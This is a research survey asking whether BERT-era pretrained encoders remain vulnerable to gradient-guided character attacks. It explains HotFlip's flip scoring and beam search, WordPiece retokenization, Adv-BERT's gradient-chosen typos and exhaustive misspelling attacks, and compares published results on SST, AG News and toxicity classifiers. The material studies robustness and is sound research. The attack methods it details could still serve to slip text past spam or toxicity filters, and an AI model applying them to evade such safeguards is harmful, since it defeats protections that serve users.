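# Whether BERT-era pretrained language models remain vulnerable to gradient-guided character attacks

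## What the question asks and why subwords complicate it

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Spam filters are a familiar example; other classifiers label news stories by topic or film reviews as favourable or hostile. Many are neural networks, which turn the text into numbers, pass the numbers through layers of arithmetic and output a probability for each category. *TCAB* (2022), a benchmark of attacks on text classifiers, traces attempts to fool them back to spammers who began evading mail filters nearly twenty years earlier.

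*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) broke a classifier that reads text letter by letter by changing only a few characters, chosen using the classifier's gradients. BERT, which Google released in 2018, and relatives such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders pretrained on large text collections and then trained further, or fine-tuned, for one task. They take in words and chunks of words, called subwords, rather than letters, so HotFlip does not carry over to them directly, but they are not necessarily any safer.

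### Small edits, and what the attacker knows

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model err, although a human reader would still give the original answer. In one example from the HotFlip paper, a classifier labels a news item about the township of Soweto marking its hundredth birthday "in a mood of optimism" as World, with 57% confidence. When one letter is changed, so that "mood" becomes "mooP", the classifier labels the item Sci/Tech with 95% confidence.

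For character edits, the usual measure of "slightly" is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with the word Hello. Dropping one l gives Helo, at distance 1. Haloo is at distance 2, because the e becomes an a and the second l becomes an o.

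A small edit distance makes it likely, but not certain, that readers still understand the text. Edit distance correctly places "This film is good" closer to "This film is goodd" (one edit) than to "This film is bad" (three edits). But changing one letter also turns "not" into "now", which can change the correct answer. When it does, a model that changes its answer has not made a mistake.

Even at distance 1, an attacker has many possible edits to search. SST-2 is a dataset of sentences from film reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Abad Rocamora and colleagues count about 214 places in an average SST-2 sentence where an edit can go (every character, plus every gap before, between and after them) and an alphabet of 55 characters. The average sentence therefore has up to about 12,000 one-edit variants. For two edits, the upper limit is over a hundred million. An attacker needs a way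 to guess which edits are worth trying, and the options depend on what the attacker knows about the model.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on machine learning partly by what the attacker knows. For text, the main distinction is between white-box attacks, which use the model's parameters and gradients, and query-based or black-box attacks, which only submit inputs and read the model's outputs. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on Bangla-language models, makes much the same distinction.

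The loss is a single number that measures a network's error on an input. It is high when the model gives the correct category a low probability. The gradient gives the derivative of the loss for each number in the input, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that number increased slightly. Computing it takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. A gradient-guided attack uses the gradient to choose where to edit, what to substitute, or both, whereas a query-based attack has to submit candidates and observe the results.

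An attacker who has the model's parameters can also run the model, so white-box access includes everything a query-based attacker has. If a gradient-guided attack does worse than a query-based one on the same model with the same edit limit, the gap reflects a weakness in the gradient-guided attack.

### Two ways to score an attack

Researchers report results in two forms that are easy to mix up. Attack success rate is the share of originally correct inputs that the attack turns into errors. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Inputs that the model got wrong from the start drop out of the success rate but count against the model in adversarial accuracy. With clean accuracy as the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right,

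adversarial accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate).

The documentation for TextAttack, a software library for running such attacks, includes a small worked example in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* The target is an LSTM, a type of network older than the transformer, which correctly classifies 157 of 200 film reviews. The attack flips 128 of those 157, a success rate of 81.5%, leaving 29 of the 200 reviews (14.5%) correctly classified.

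The same conversion works for BERT. In 2024 Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested their attack on a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2, allowing one edit per sentence. Clean accuracy was 92.43% and the attack's success rate was 64.02%, so adversarial accuracy was 0.9243 × 0.3598, or about 33.3%. BERT classified roughly 806 of the 872 sentences correctly before the attack and 290 after it.

A success rate can't be converted to accuracy under attack without the clean accuracy. A hypothetical second model with the same 64.02% success rate but a clean accuracy of only 80% would have 28.8% accuracy under attack, yet the two models would look equal in a table of success rates. The number of permitted edits also matters, because a higher limit keeps every option the attacker had under a lower one and adds more.

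### What goes into the network

Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level CNN-LSTM classifier. Its input is a series of one-hot vectors, one per character. Each vector has a slot for every symbol in the alphabet, with a 1 in the slot for that character and 0s elsewhere. A convolutional layer (the CNN) slides a window over the letters of each word and builds a vector for the word. A recurrent network (the LSTM) then processes the word vectors in order, and a final layer turns the result into probabilities.

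Every computation from the one-hot vectors onward is differentiable, so the gradient has an entry for every character at every position, including characters that are absent from the text. The last position in "mood" has one entry for d and another for P. The difference between them estimates how replacing d with P would change the loss, and HotFlip uses such estimates to choose its edits.

BERT's subword tokenizer, WordPiece, is a fixed procedure that splits text into pieces from a vocabulary before the network receives it. *Fast WordPiece Tokenization* (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020) describes the steps. WordPiece first cuts the text into words at spaces and punctuation. Within each word, it takes the longest opening stretch that the vocabulary contains, then the longest stretch of what remains, and so on to the end. Pieces that continue a word are marked with ##, so johanson may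 become johan, ##son. If the pieces cannot cover a word, the whole word becomes a single "unknown" token.

Because the procedure always takes the longest match, a change at the end of a word can undo the match at its beginning. Song and colleagues use a toy vocabulary in which abcdx is one token. Replacing the x with a z changes the split to a, ##b, ##c, ##dz, and deleting the x produces the unknown token.

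Liu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution*, give the example of boston, which is one token. Changing the t to an f produces bosfon, which splits into three tokens (bo, ##sf, ##on). The edit distance is only 1, but three different vectors replace the vector for boston, and everything after it in the sentence moves two positions along. None of the three pieces has any particular connection with the city, so the network can recover the word only if it has learned in training to put such fragments together. Liu and colleagues describe a general pattern in which correctly spelled words stay whole or split into a few pieces, while misspelled words split into more.

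This new split of an edited text is called retokenization, and it seems to matter far more than replacing a whole word with the unknown token. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues looked for the unknown token in the sentences their attack on BERT produced. They found it in none of the sentences from four of the five datasets and in about 11% of those from the fifth, where the attack could use some characters that BERT's tokenizer does not recognise.

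### Where the gradient stops

In symbols, with S for the text, a BERT-type classifier has the form

f(S) = g(G(S)T).

G is the tokenizer. It splits the text S into n pieces, represented as a matrix of n rows, each a one-hot vector over the vocabulary. T is the embedding table, which holds a row of d numbers (an embedding) for every piece in the vocabulary. The product G(S)T gives the embeddings of the n pieces in the text, and g is the rest of the model, made up of the transformer layers and the final classifying layer.

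Let E = G(S)T be those embeddings, and let L(g(E), y) be the loss when the correct category is y. Since g is differentiable, the derivative ∂L/∂E exists, and it is an n × d matrix with one gradient for each subword embedding. The product (∂L/∂E)Tᵀ has an entry for every vocabulary piece at every position, so an attacker can estimate how swapping one whole piece for another would change the loss, much as HotFlip does with letters.

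Using the chain rule to differentiate with respect to a character would also require the derivative of G, which doesn't exist because G is a look-up procedure on strings. G is undefined for a letter that is 99% t and 1% f, and its output jumps when t changes to f. Changing the t in "boston" to f, for example, takes the output from one row to three.

Liu and colleagues concluded in 2022 that white-box attacks by single-character changes are impossible against transformers because the gradient of characters is unavailable. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also describe HotFlip's strategy as valid only for character-level models. Both are right that subword models have no character gradient, but the embedding gradient can still be useful. Liu and colleagues' own attack, CWBA, uses it to swap subwords so that the result looks like a misspelling.

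Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, found another way round. They list the one-character variants z of a sentence x and pick the one that maximises

⟨∇L, E(z) − E(x)⟩,

the inner product of the gradient at the original sentence with the change in the embeddings. The gradient ranks ready-made candidates and plays no part in creating them. The saving is considerable, since each candidate costs a tokenization and a table look-up instead of a pass through the whole network.

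It is unclear how accurate the ranking is. The inner product is a first-order estimate, which is reliable for small steps, but Cohen and colleagues observe that edits that break a token move the embeddings far from their original values. The subtraction also requires E(z) and E(x) to have the same shape, so if one has one row and the other has three, they need padding or pooling first.

Cohen and colleagues used the ranking to produce training examples, not to measure an attack. On BLESS, a task of classifying the relation between two words, their method raised a DeBERTa model's accuracy on inputs with deleted letters from 60.67% to 65.14%. This is encouraging, but they did not compare it with a model trained on randomly chosen misspellings, so the gain could come from training on misspellings of any sort.

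### Three questions in one

"Is BERT still vulnerable to gradient-guided character attacks?" sounds like one question. It runs together three, and the answers need not agree.

Whether small character edits fool BERT depends on which errors exist, regardless of how they are found. The 2024 result on SST-2 largely answers this question for one model and one dataset. For 516 of the 806 sentences that BERT had classified correctly, the attack found a single edit that made BERT wrong. It used no gradients. It also did not try every possible edit, so the true number could be higher, though any edit that changed the meaning for a human reader would not count.

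To test whether gradients help find harmful character edits, we can compare two attacks on the same model with the same allowance of edits, one with gradients and one without, and record what each finds and how much computation it uses. A poor result for the gradient-guided attack would be weak evidence that BERT is robust, because the harmful edits may still exist and the tokenizer may block only one way of finding them. Even if HotFlip cannot run on BERT, BERT may still be vulnerable to character edits.

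A high success rate against BERT does not show whether BERT resists attacks better than older models did, because the older model might have done worse under the same attack. HotFlip's published results are not a fair comparison. That attack ran on news articles and could change up to a tenth of the characters, while the attack on BERT ran on single sentences from film reviews and could change only one character.

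Retokenizing a misspelled word into three unfamiliar pieces does not necessarily disturb BERT more than one wrong letter disturbs the older character-level classifier, because a single letter can also change how that classifier represents a word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the vector their CNN-LSTM built for the misspelling was closest to that of the real word "moral".

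## HotFlip against a character-level CNN-LSTM

HotFlip estimates how much replacing each character in a text with another would raise the classifier's loss. It makes the replacement with the highest estimate, recomputes the estimates on the altered text, and repeats until the classifier fails or it reaches the edit limit. Ebrahimi and colleagues presented the method at the 2018 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

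### Scoring a flip

Let J be the loss on a text. (From here on, L is the length of the text in characters.) A flip from character a to character b at one position is a vector v with −1 in that position's slot for a, +1 in its slot for b, and 0 everywhere else. Adding v to the one-hot input gives the one-hot input of the altered text. The estimated rise in loss is the inner product of v with the gradient:

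∇J · v = ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

In words, it is the gradient entry for b minus the gradient entry for a at that position.

Take an alphabet of three letters and the text "cab", with these invented gradient values:

| Position | Current letter | Entry for a | Entry for b | Entry for c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | a | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 3 | b | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Of the six possible flips, replacing the a at position 2 with b gains the most. The entry for b there is 0.5 and the entry for the current a is −0.4, so the gain is 0.5 − (−0.4) = 0.9, and HotFlip turns "cab" into "cbb". The largest entry in the table is 0.6, for an a at position 3, but that flip gains only 0.4 because the b already there has an entry of 0.2. Computing the whole table takes one forward and one backward pass. Measuring the six flips exactly would take six forward passes, and for a news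 article it would take thousands.

The estimate assumes that the loss keeps changing at the slope measured at the original text, but a flip is a large step, because one slot drops from 1 to 0 while another rises from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018) tested the estimate's accuracy on a character-level translation model in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*. They made the most promising flip in every word of each German test sentence and compared the predicted rise in loss with the actual rise. The rank correlation was 0.61, which is high enough for ranking candidate flips but not for relying on the size of any one estimate. For the news classifier, Ebrahimi and colleagues reported that using gradients took about one extra flip per text.

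### Insertions, deletions and sequences of edits

Inserting a character shifts the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip represents an insertion as a series of flips from that position to the end of the word. It represents a deletion similarly, with the letters shifting left.

Suppose an empty padding slot follows "cab", and the gradient entries at that slot are −0.3 for b and 0 for padding. Inserting a b after the c gives "cbab" and takes three flips: a to b at position 2 (+0.9), b to a at position 3 (+0.4), and padding to b at position 4 (−0.3). The total is 1.0, slightly above the 0.9 for the single flip.

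A chain of flips is a longer vector than a single flip, though, so Ebrahimi and colleagues divide each estimate by the length of its vector to make the estimates comparable. Every flip contributes one −1 and one +1, so a chain of N flips has length √(2N). The insertion now scores 1.0/√6, or about 0.41, and the plain flip scores 0.9/√2, or about 0.64, so HotFlip chooses the flip. The correction may not matter much in practice, since Ebrahimi and colleagues tried two versions of it in the 2018 translation work and found that neither had much effect.

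One edit is often not enough, and the best pair of edits need not contain the best single edit. HotFlip therefore uses beam search. At each step it keeps the b highest-scoring sequences of edits, computes a new gradient on each altered text, and extends each sequence with new edits. A sequence's score is the sum of the estimates for its edits, each taken from the gradient computed just before that edit. With b = 1 this becomes greedy search, which never reconsiders an earlier choice.

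With a beam of width b and up to r edits, the search needs on the order of br forward passes and as many backward passes. Scoring every possible next edit exactly would need on the order of brL|V| forward passes, where L is the length of the text in characters and |V| is the size of the alphabet. For a hypothetical 240-character article, with an alphabet of 70, a beam width of 10 and up to 24 edits, the search would need on the order of 240 passes in each direction, while exact scoring would need about four million forward passes.

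### The attack on news articles

The target follows a design that Kim, Jernite and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Character-Aware Neural Language Models* to predict the next word of a text. In the 2018 version, each character has a vector of 25 numbers, and the convolutional layer has 1,000 filters, each six characters wide. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response within a word. A "highway" layer, which transforms part of its input and passes the rest through unchanged, turns those responses into the word's vector. A two-layer LSTM then processes the word vectors.

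Ebrahimi and colleagues trained this network on AG News, which has 120,000 training and 7,600 test articles divided equally among four classes: World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. The attack used a beam width of 10 and could change up to 10% of an article's characters. It could not make edits that produced a vocabulary word, because turning one real word into another is more likely to change the meaning.

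The HotFlip paper attacked a tenth of the test articles and counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave a wrong answer with a set minimum confidence. Even at a required confidence of 0.9, beam search succeeded on more than 90% of the articles. Greedy search did worse, especially at high confidence thresholds.

At a required confidence of 0.5, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, give figures that put the average AG News article somewhere between 221 and 248 characters, so 4.18% is roughly nine or ten characters. The single-letter examples that made HotFlip memorable are therefore its best cases. (The confidence requirement inflates the figure somewhat, since with four categories a wrong answer can win with much less than 50%.)

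About 80% of the chosen edits were flips, and deletions outnumbered insertions by two to one. Insertions may have been scarce because HotFlip estimates their effect poorly. It treats an insertion as a chain of flips and adds up a predicted effect for every letter that moves. But the network keeps each filter's strongest response wherever in the word it occurs, so shifting letters by one place leaves many responses unchanged.

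Ebrahimi and colleagues also tested a baseline attack that made random character changes without using gradients, and it did much worse than HotFlip. This baseline is weak, since an attacker limited to queries can search far more cleverly than by making random changes.

*White-to-Black* (Gil, Chai and colleagues, 2019) independently reported a similar result on a different network, a character-level classifier of toxic comments built on a GRU (a relative of the LSTM). Random flips took 56 attempts on average to change the classification of a toxic comment. A flip-only HotFlip took 13.8 with greedy search, 4.6 with a beam of 5 and 4.5 with a beam of 10.

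Most of the beam's benefit came from the roughly 15% of comments that mostly repeated the same profanities, where the attack had to disguise many words. On the other 85%, greedy search needed 2.24 flips and the beam of 10 needed 2.16, against nearly 25 for random flips. Gil and colleagues also built a slower variant that shortlists flips by gradient, then runs the classifier on the shortlist to get exact scores. It needed 3.2 flips on average across all comments. This variant and the beam of 10 differed by a little over one flip, which is close to the one-flip penalty on the news classifier.

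### Training the classifier to resist

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained four versions of the news classifier and attacked each one on the full test set, this time with flips only and no confidence requirement. The last column below is calculated from their figures using the formula in the previous section.

| Training | Error on clean articles | Attack success rate | Accuracy under attack |
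|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| With random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| With noise added to the character embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| With HotFlip examples | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

HotFlip training was clearly the best of the four, but the model still misclassified more than two thirds of the articles it had classified correctly before the attack. Under attack, the ordinary model got about 130 of the 7,600 articles right and the HotFlip-trained model got about 2,150.

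Error on clean articles fell from 8.27% to 7.65%, a difference of 47 articles. An error rate near 8% on a test set of this size has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, so chance could account for much of the gain. The result is still good evidence that the training did not reduce accuracy on clean articles.

Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to the weakness of the attack they used during training. A full beam search on every training article would have been too slow, so they computed one gradient on the clean article and applied the top-scoring flips all at once. The test attack recomputes the gradient as it goes, so it can account for interactions between flips. Two flips in the same word can both score highly because each destroys the same feature, in which case the second adds nothing. A flip can also become damaging only after another has been made,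 and a model trained on the one-shot attack may rarely see such combinations.

The problem was probably the choice of character flips in training rather than their number. The training examples had 20% of their characters flipped, twice the limit in the main attack, but these flips were less well chosen than those at test time. The row for random changes also suggests this, since training on random misspellings barely helped against chosen ones.

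### Readers, and a version for whole words

To check that people would still give altered articles their original labels, Ebrahimi and colleagues took 600 articles that the classifier had labeled correctly, altered half of them so that the classifier mislabeled them, and asked at least three crowd workers to label each article. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

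The study shows that readers can still identify the topic of a news article after the attack. It does not show that the edits are hard to notice, and an article with ten wrong characters looks damaged. Choosing among four broad topics is also an easy test of meaning, because a few sports terms are almost enough to identify a sports article. In 2019, Gil and colleagues found a similarly small drop in toxicity judgments, with annotators calling 89.8% of the original toxic comments toxic and 87.6% of the altered ones.

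Ebrahimi and colleagues also adapted HotFlip to a classifier that reads whole words, trained on the film-review sentences of SST. The mathematics is the same, with a slot for each word instead of each character. Because swapping words can easily reverse the meaning of a sentence, they allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings (cosine similarity above 0.8) and the same part of speech. They also did not replace function words or swap one form of a word for another.

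With one or two swaps, the attack produced only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the sentences the classifier had labeled correctly. In one, "good" became "terrific" in an otherwise hostile review. The rules permit very few swaps for each word, whereas a character attack can put almost any symbol almost anywhere, so the 2% should not be read as a measure of how robust word-level models are.

### Are character-built word vectors too densely packed?

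A word-level model looks up each word in a fixed list and gives everything outside the list the same "unknown" vector, while a character-level model computes a separate vector for any string. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that character-level models are so fragile because these extra vectors pack the space of word vectors more densely, so a small edit is more likely to move a word next to an unrelated one.

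HotFlip's evidence is a table of eight altered words and the nearest neighbours of each. When "past" becomes "pas!t", its closest neighbours are "pasturing", "pasture" and "pastor". When "lowered" loses its l, its nearest neighbours include "powered" and "empowered". HotFlip selected these examples because the original word was missing from the five nearest neighbours, so they show that such jumps happen but not how often. One of the eight changes also turns "ships" into "hips", which is itself an English word.

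The convolutional filters offer a simpler explanation. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) points out that such filters learn to match specific short character sequences, so a misspelling that breaks those sequences can produce a radically different encoding. Each filter in the news classifier spans six characters. When "mood" becomes "mooP", the wrong letter falls in nearly every window that covers any part of the word, so almost none of the evidence for "mood" survives. This would happen regardless of how crowded the surrounding space was.

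There is also a mathematical limit on how far an edit can move this kind of model. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues derived one for character-level classifiers made of convolutional layers without an LSTM. Define the margin as the score of the correct category minus the score of a rival. With a single convolutional layer,

change in margin ≤ ‖w_y − w_ŷ‖ · M(K) · M(E) · d

where d is the edit distance. M(E) depends on the size of the character embeddings and the distances between them, M(K) on the size of the filter weights, and the first factor on how differently the final layer weights the two categories. The density of word vectors appears nowhere in the formula. A model with small enough weights cannot react strongly to one edit, however many words lie nearby.

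They then trained models that keep the product of the first three factors at or below 1. On 1,000 AG News articles, their best model classified 74.80% correctly, and 62.07% stayed correct under every possible single edit, so one edit could break only about 17% of its correct answers. The constraint sharply reduced clean accuracy on SST-2, from 87.2% to 66.6%. Even so, if vectors built from characters were fragile as a general law, we would expect one edit to break a larger share of correct answers.

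How far a misspelling shifts a word's embedding also depends on how the embeddings were trained. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (2022) describes word embeddings built from spelling and trained on Facebook posts. When words were misspelled by swapping letters or hitting a neighbouring key, their embeddings stayed closer to those of the original words than they did with FastText, an older method.

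Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* that the same random misspellings hurt a character-level model less than subword models. The density argument would also lead us to expect the opposite. They gave CANINE, a pretrained character-level transformer, and the subword models BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT the same further training, and tested them on rating how similar two sentences are in meaning. When each character had a 10% chance of being replaced at random, CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text and the subword models kept 49% to 55%.

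This weakens the claim that character-level models are inherently fragile, but it does not settle how they fare under attack. CANINE is a very different network from a CNN-LSTM. The gap between 56 random flips and 4.5 chosen flips on the toxicity classifier also shows that random errors are a poor substitute for chosen ones.

The explanation's prediction for BERT depends on what "dense" means. If it means that every string gets its own representation, BERT should be just as exposed, since its tokenizer can split almost any misspelling into known pieces and rarely falls back on the unknown token. If it means that words with similar spellings have similar vectors, BERT should be less prone to this particular failure, because its vocabulary stores common words as separate entries and nothing forces the vectors for "local" and "moral" to be close. An edit would then tend to remove a word's meaning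 from the input rather than replace it with the meaning of a similarly spelled word.

Measurements on single words fit the second picture better. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, misspelled sentiment words, using one-edit typos and drawn-out spellings such as "taaasty", and compared BERT's vectors before and after. When the misspelling broke up a word that had been a single token, the average cosine similarity was 0.29. The baseline, the similarity between the original words and the unrelated word "the", was 0.69. When some of the word's original pieces survived the misspelling, the similarity was 0.58. ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, showed the same ordering. For RoBERTa, broken-up single tokens also scored below the baseline (0.54 against 0.72), but words that kept some of their pieces scored above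 it (0.76).

A misspelled word's BERT vector can therefore be less similar to the vector for the correct spelling than the vector for "the" is. These words were tested in isolation, however, and in a sentence the surrounding words may make up for the loss. A large shift in the vector also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. *CharBERT* (2020), which adds character information to a BERT-type model, reports results that conflict with an earlier finding that models whose representations change less under misspelling are more robust.

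If character edits mostly make words unrecognisable to BERT, choosing which word to misspell should matter more than choosing which letter to use. An attack that finds the words BERT relies on and misspells them almost arbitrarily could then do nearly as well as one that also optimises the letter, and it would not need a character gradient.

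## Misspellings tested on LSTMs and on BERT

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) tests the same misspelling attack on three LSTM classifiers and a fine-tuned BERT. The paper is mainly about a spelling corrector that runs before the classifier, but its results for the undefended models compare BERT directly with the LSTMs.

All four models label film-review sentences from SST as positive or negative. The three LSTMs process each sentence in both directions and differ in how they represent a word. The word-only model looks up a vector for each word in a fixed list. The character-only model uses a second LSTM to compute a vector from the word's letters, and the word-and-character model joins the two kinds of vector. None of the three has convolutional filters, unlike the CNN-LSTM that HotFlip attacked.

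### Trying every permitted edit

The attack uses no gradients. It can swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with a neighbour on the keyboard, always inside words of at least four letters. With one edit allowed, it tries the permitted edits one by one until the classifier gives a wrong answer. With two, it keeps the single edit that most lowers the classifier's confidence in the correct answer, then tries every permitted edit on the remaining words.

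The table gives the 2019 results as the percentage of sentences still classified correctly, after one edit and then after two.

| Edits allowed | Word-only LSTM | Character-only LSTM | Word-and-character LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 70.3 | 80.5 | 90.3 |
| Swap | 64.3 / 53.6 | 53.6 / 42.9 | 63.9 / 52.3 | 64.1 / 47.4 |
| Drop | 63.7 / 52.7 | 48.8 / 37.1 | 62.8 / 50.8 | 59.2 / 39.9 |
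| Add | 60.0 / 43.2 | 33.8 / 14.8 | 57.8 / 39.8 | 46.2 / 26.4 |
| Keyboard | 60.2 / 42.4 | 40.8 / 22.0 | 58.4 / 40.8 | 54.3 / 34.9 |
| Any of the four | 58.6 / 40.2 | 32.6 / 14.0 | 56.6 / 35.6 | 45.8 / 24.6 |

The paper's headline result, BERT's fall from 90.3% to 45.8% accuracy after one edit, applies when the attacker can choose among all four kinds of edit. With swaps alone, accuracy falls to 64.1%. In a human study, people still recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones. When BERT had to decide whether two sentences were paraphrases, its accuracy on 200 sentence pairs fell from 89% to 60% with one edit and 31% with two.

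The one-edit search tries every allowed edit, so its result is exact for this set of edits. It found a harmful edit for about 49% of the sentences that BERT had classified correctly. A gradient-guided attack limited to the same edits could not have broken more sentences, although it might have found the harmful edits with fewer passes through the network. The two-edit search fixes its first edit before looking for the second, so it can miss harmful pairs, and the true accuracy under two edits could be lower than the reported figures.

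### Is BERT easier to break than an LSTM?

The answer depends partly on how we score the attack. We calculated these figures from the table above for an attacker who can use any of the four edits.

| Model | Accuracy lost, one edit (points) | Attack success rate, one edit | Attack success rate, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-only LSTM | 20.6 | 26.0% | 49.2% |
| Word-and-character LSTM | 23.9 | 29.7% | 55.8% |
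| BERT | 44.5 | 49.3% | 72.8% |
| Character-only LSTM | 37.7 | 53.6% | 80.1% |

BERT loses the most accuracy, but it also starts with the most. Measured by attack success rate, the character-only LSTM is slightly easier to break than BERT, and the two models with word vectors are much harder to break. After a single edit, BERT goes from about 11 points ahead of the word-only LSTM to about 13 points behind it.

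Pruthi and colleagues explain this by the number of different inputs an attacker can produce. For the word-only model, misspelling "beautiful" does little more than remove the word, but the character-only LSTM and BERT receive a different input for each misspelling, so the attacker can keep trying until one works.

There is only one way to swap two neighbouring letters, but an attacker who adds a letter can choose any letter of the alphabet. The one-edit success rate rises from 23.8% with swaps to 51.9% with additions for the character-only LSTM, and by less for BERT, from 29.0% to 48.8%. This weakly supports the idea that the exact letter matters less to BERT than to a character-level model. But it still matters a good deal, so an attacker who found the right word and misspelled it arbitrarily would probably miss many of BERT's errors.

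BERT withstands whole-word replacement better than the older models do. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, a query-based attack that deletes each word in turn to measure how much the classifier relies on it, then replaces the most important words with synonyms. On short film reviews, the attack reduced accuracy to 2.8% for a CNN, 3.1% for an LSTM and 11.5% for BERT. On AG News, the figures were 1.5%, 3.8% and 12.5%. BERT kept the highest accuracy on all five classification datasets, and the attack had to replace a larger share of the words to fool it.

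Both older models in that experiment look words up in a list, as Pruthi and colleagues' word-only LSTM does. The list limits what an attacker can do with misspellings, but it does not protect against synonyms that are also in the list. BERT's pretraining probably helps with synonyms, because they appear in similar contexts in the training text, but it probably helps much less with fragments of a misspelled word.

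BERT was more robust than word-level LSTMs to synonyms but less robust to misspellings. It was about as easy to break with one misspelling as the character-only LSTM, the closest of these models to HotFlip's target, and somewhat harder to break with two. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subwords, because the LSTM was also far smaller, had no pretraining and was a poor classifier even without misspellings.

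### Adv-BERT: a gradient for the word, a typo for the letters

Trying every permitted edit requires one pass through the network per candidate. The gradient with respect to the subword embeddings can shorten the search by identifying a word to misspell. Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) tested a partly gradient-guided method of this kind in *Adv-BERT*.

The method splits the sentence into subwords and computes the gradient of the loss for each subword's embedding. It uses the norm, or length, of each gradient to measure how sensitive the loss is to that subword. It then selects the word containing the subword with the largest norm and generates six kinds of typos for it: insertions, deletions, swaps, hits on a neighbouring key, spellings that follow the pronunciation, and common misspellings from a Wikipedia list. It runs BERT on each version and stops if one gives a wrong answer. Otherwise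 it keeps a high-scoring typo and repeats the process with new gradients, up to a limit of K typos.

In one sentence, the method picked "inspire" and changed it to "inspird", which BERT's tokenizer splits into ins, ##pi and ##rd.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues (2020) also misspelled the word with the smallest gradient norm and a randomly chosen word. They attacked a BERT model with 92.9% accuracy on the SST development set. Its accuracy under attack was as follows:

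| Typos allowed (K) | Largest gradient | Random word | Smallest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 86.1% | 91.7% |
| 2 | 62.3% | 80.6% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 74.8% | 89.0% |
| 5 | 53.6% | 60.8% | 87.2% |
| 7 | 53.0% | 51.6% | 84.9% |
| 10 | 53.0% | 39.3% | 83.9% |

(Another table in the paper gives 70.3% instead of 69.0% for one typo in the word with the largest gradient. The difference is too small to affect the argument.)

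All three versions generate typos in the same way and test them by running BERT, so the differences between the columns come from the choice of word. With one typo, the attack succeeds about 26% of the time when it targets the word with the largest gradient, 7% for a random word and 1% for the word with the smallest gradient. The gradient is therefore a useful guide to which words BERT relies on.

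Gradient-based choice loses its advantage by the seventh typo, after which random choice does better. Sun and colleagues explain that the words with the largest gradients already contain typos by then, so the method keeps altering those words instead of new ones. The problem seems to be the selection rule more than the gradients themselves. A rule that skipped misspelled words would go on to words with smaller gradients, but Sun and colleagues did not test one. They suggest mixing gradient-based and random choices instead.

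Even with one typo, choosing only the word with the largest gradient seems to miss many harmful edits. Pruthi and colleagues' exhaustive search found typos that caused misclassification in 49% of the sentences their BERT model had classified correctly, about twice the share here. Some of that gap may come from differences between the two fine-tuned models or the two sets of edits. But a method that tries only one word per sentence can't find harmful typos in the others, and the word with the largest gradient isn't always the one whose misspelling causes the error, because the gradient reliably predicts only the effect of small changes.

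The two studies also disagree about insertions, which did the most damage to BERT in Pruthi and colleagues' 2019 experiment but the least in Sun and colleagues' 2020 experiment, where hitting a neighbouring key was worst. Pruthi and colleagues allowed a much stronger set of insertions, since they could put any letter anywhere inside the word. Sun and colleagues' insertions follow keyboard habits, and their example turns "apple" into "applee", which may leave the original token intact.

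The choice of word mattered less in question answering. Sun and colleagues put a single typo in each question from SQuAD, a dataset in which a model answers questions from a passage of text. Before the attack, BERT's answer exactly matched the reference answer 80.4% of the time. That fell to 23.6% with a typo in the word with the largest gradient, 35.6% with one in a random word, and 41.8% with one in the word with the smallest gradient, so even the least effective choice nearly halved the score. This may be because the questions are short and few of their words are dispensable. Exact match is also a strict test, since one extra word can make an answer fail.

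#### How much does choosing the typo matter?

In Sun and colleagues' random-word column, the word is chosen at random, but the attack still tries several typos to find one that works, so the column doesn't show how BERT handles random misspellings. Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, made the typos random too, replacing a set percentage of characters with neighbouring keys. At 5%, or about five characters in an average SST-2 sentence, BERT's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell from 0.89 to 0.80. Sun and colleagues also put five typos in random words, but chose the typos by running BERT, and accuracy fell to 60.8%.

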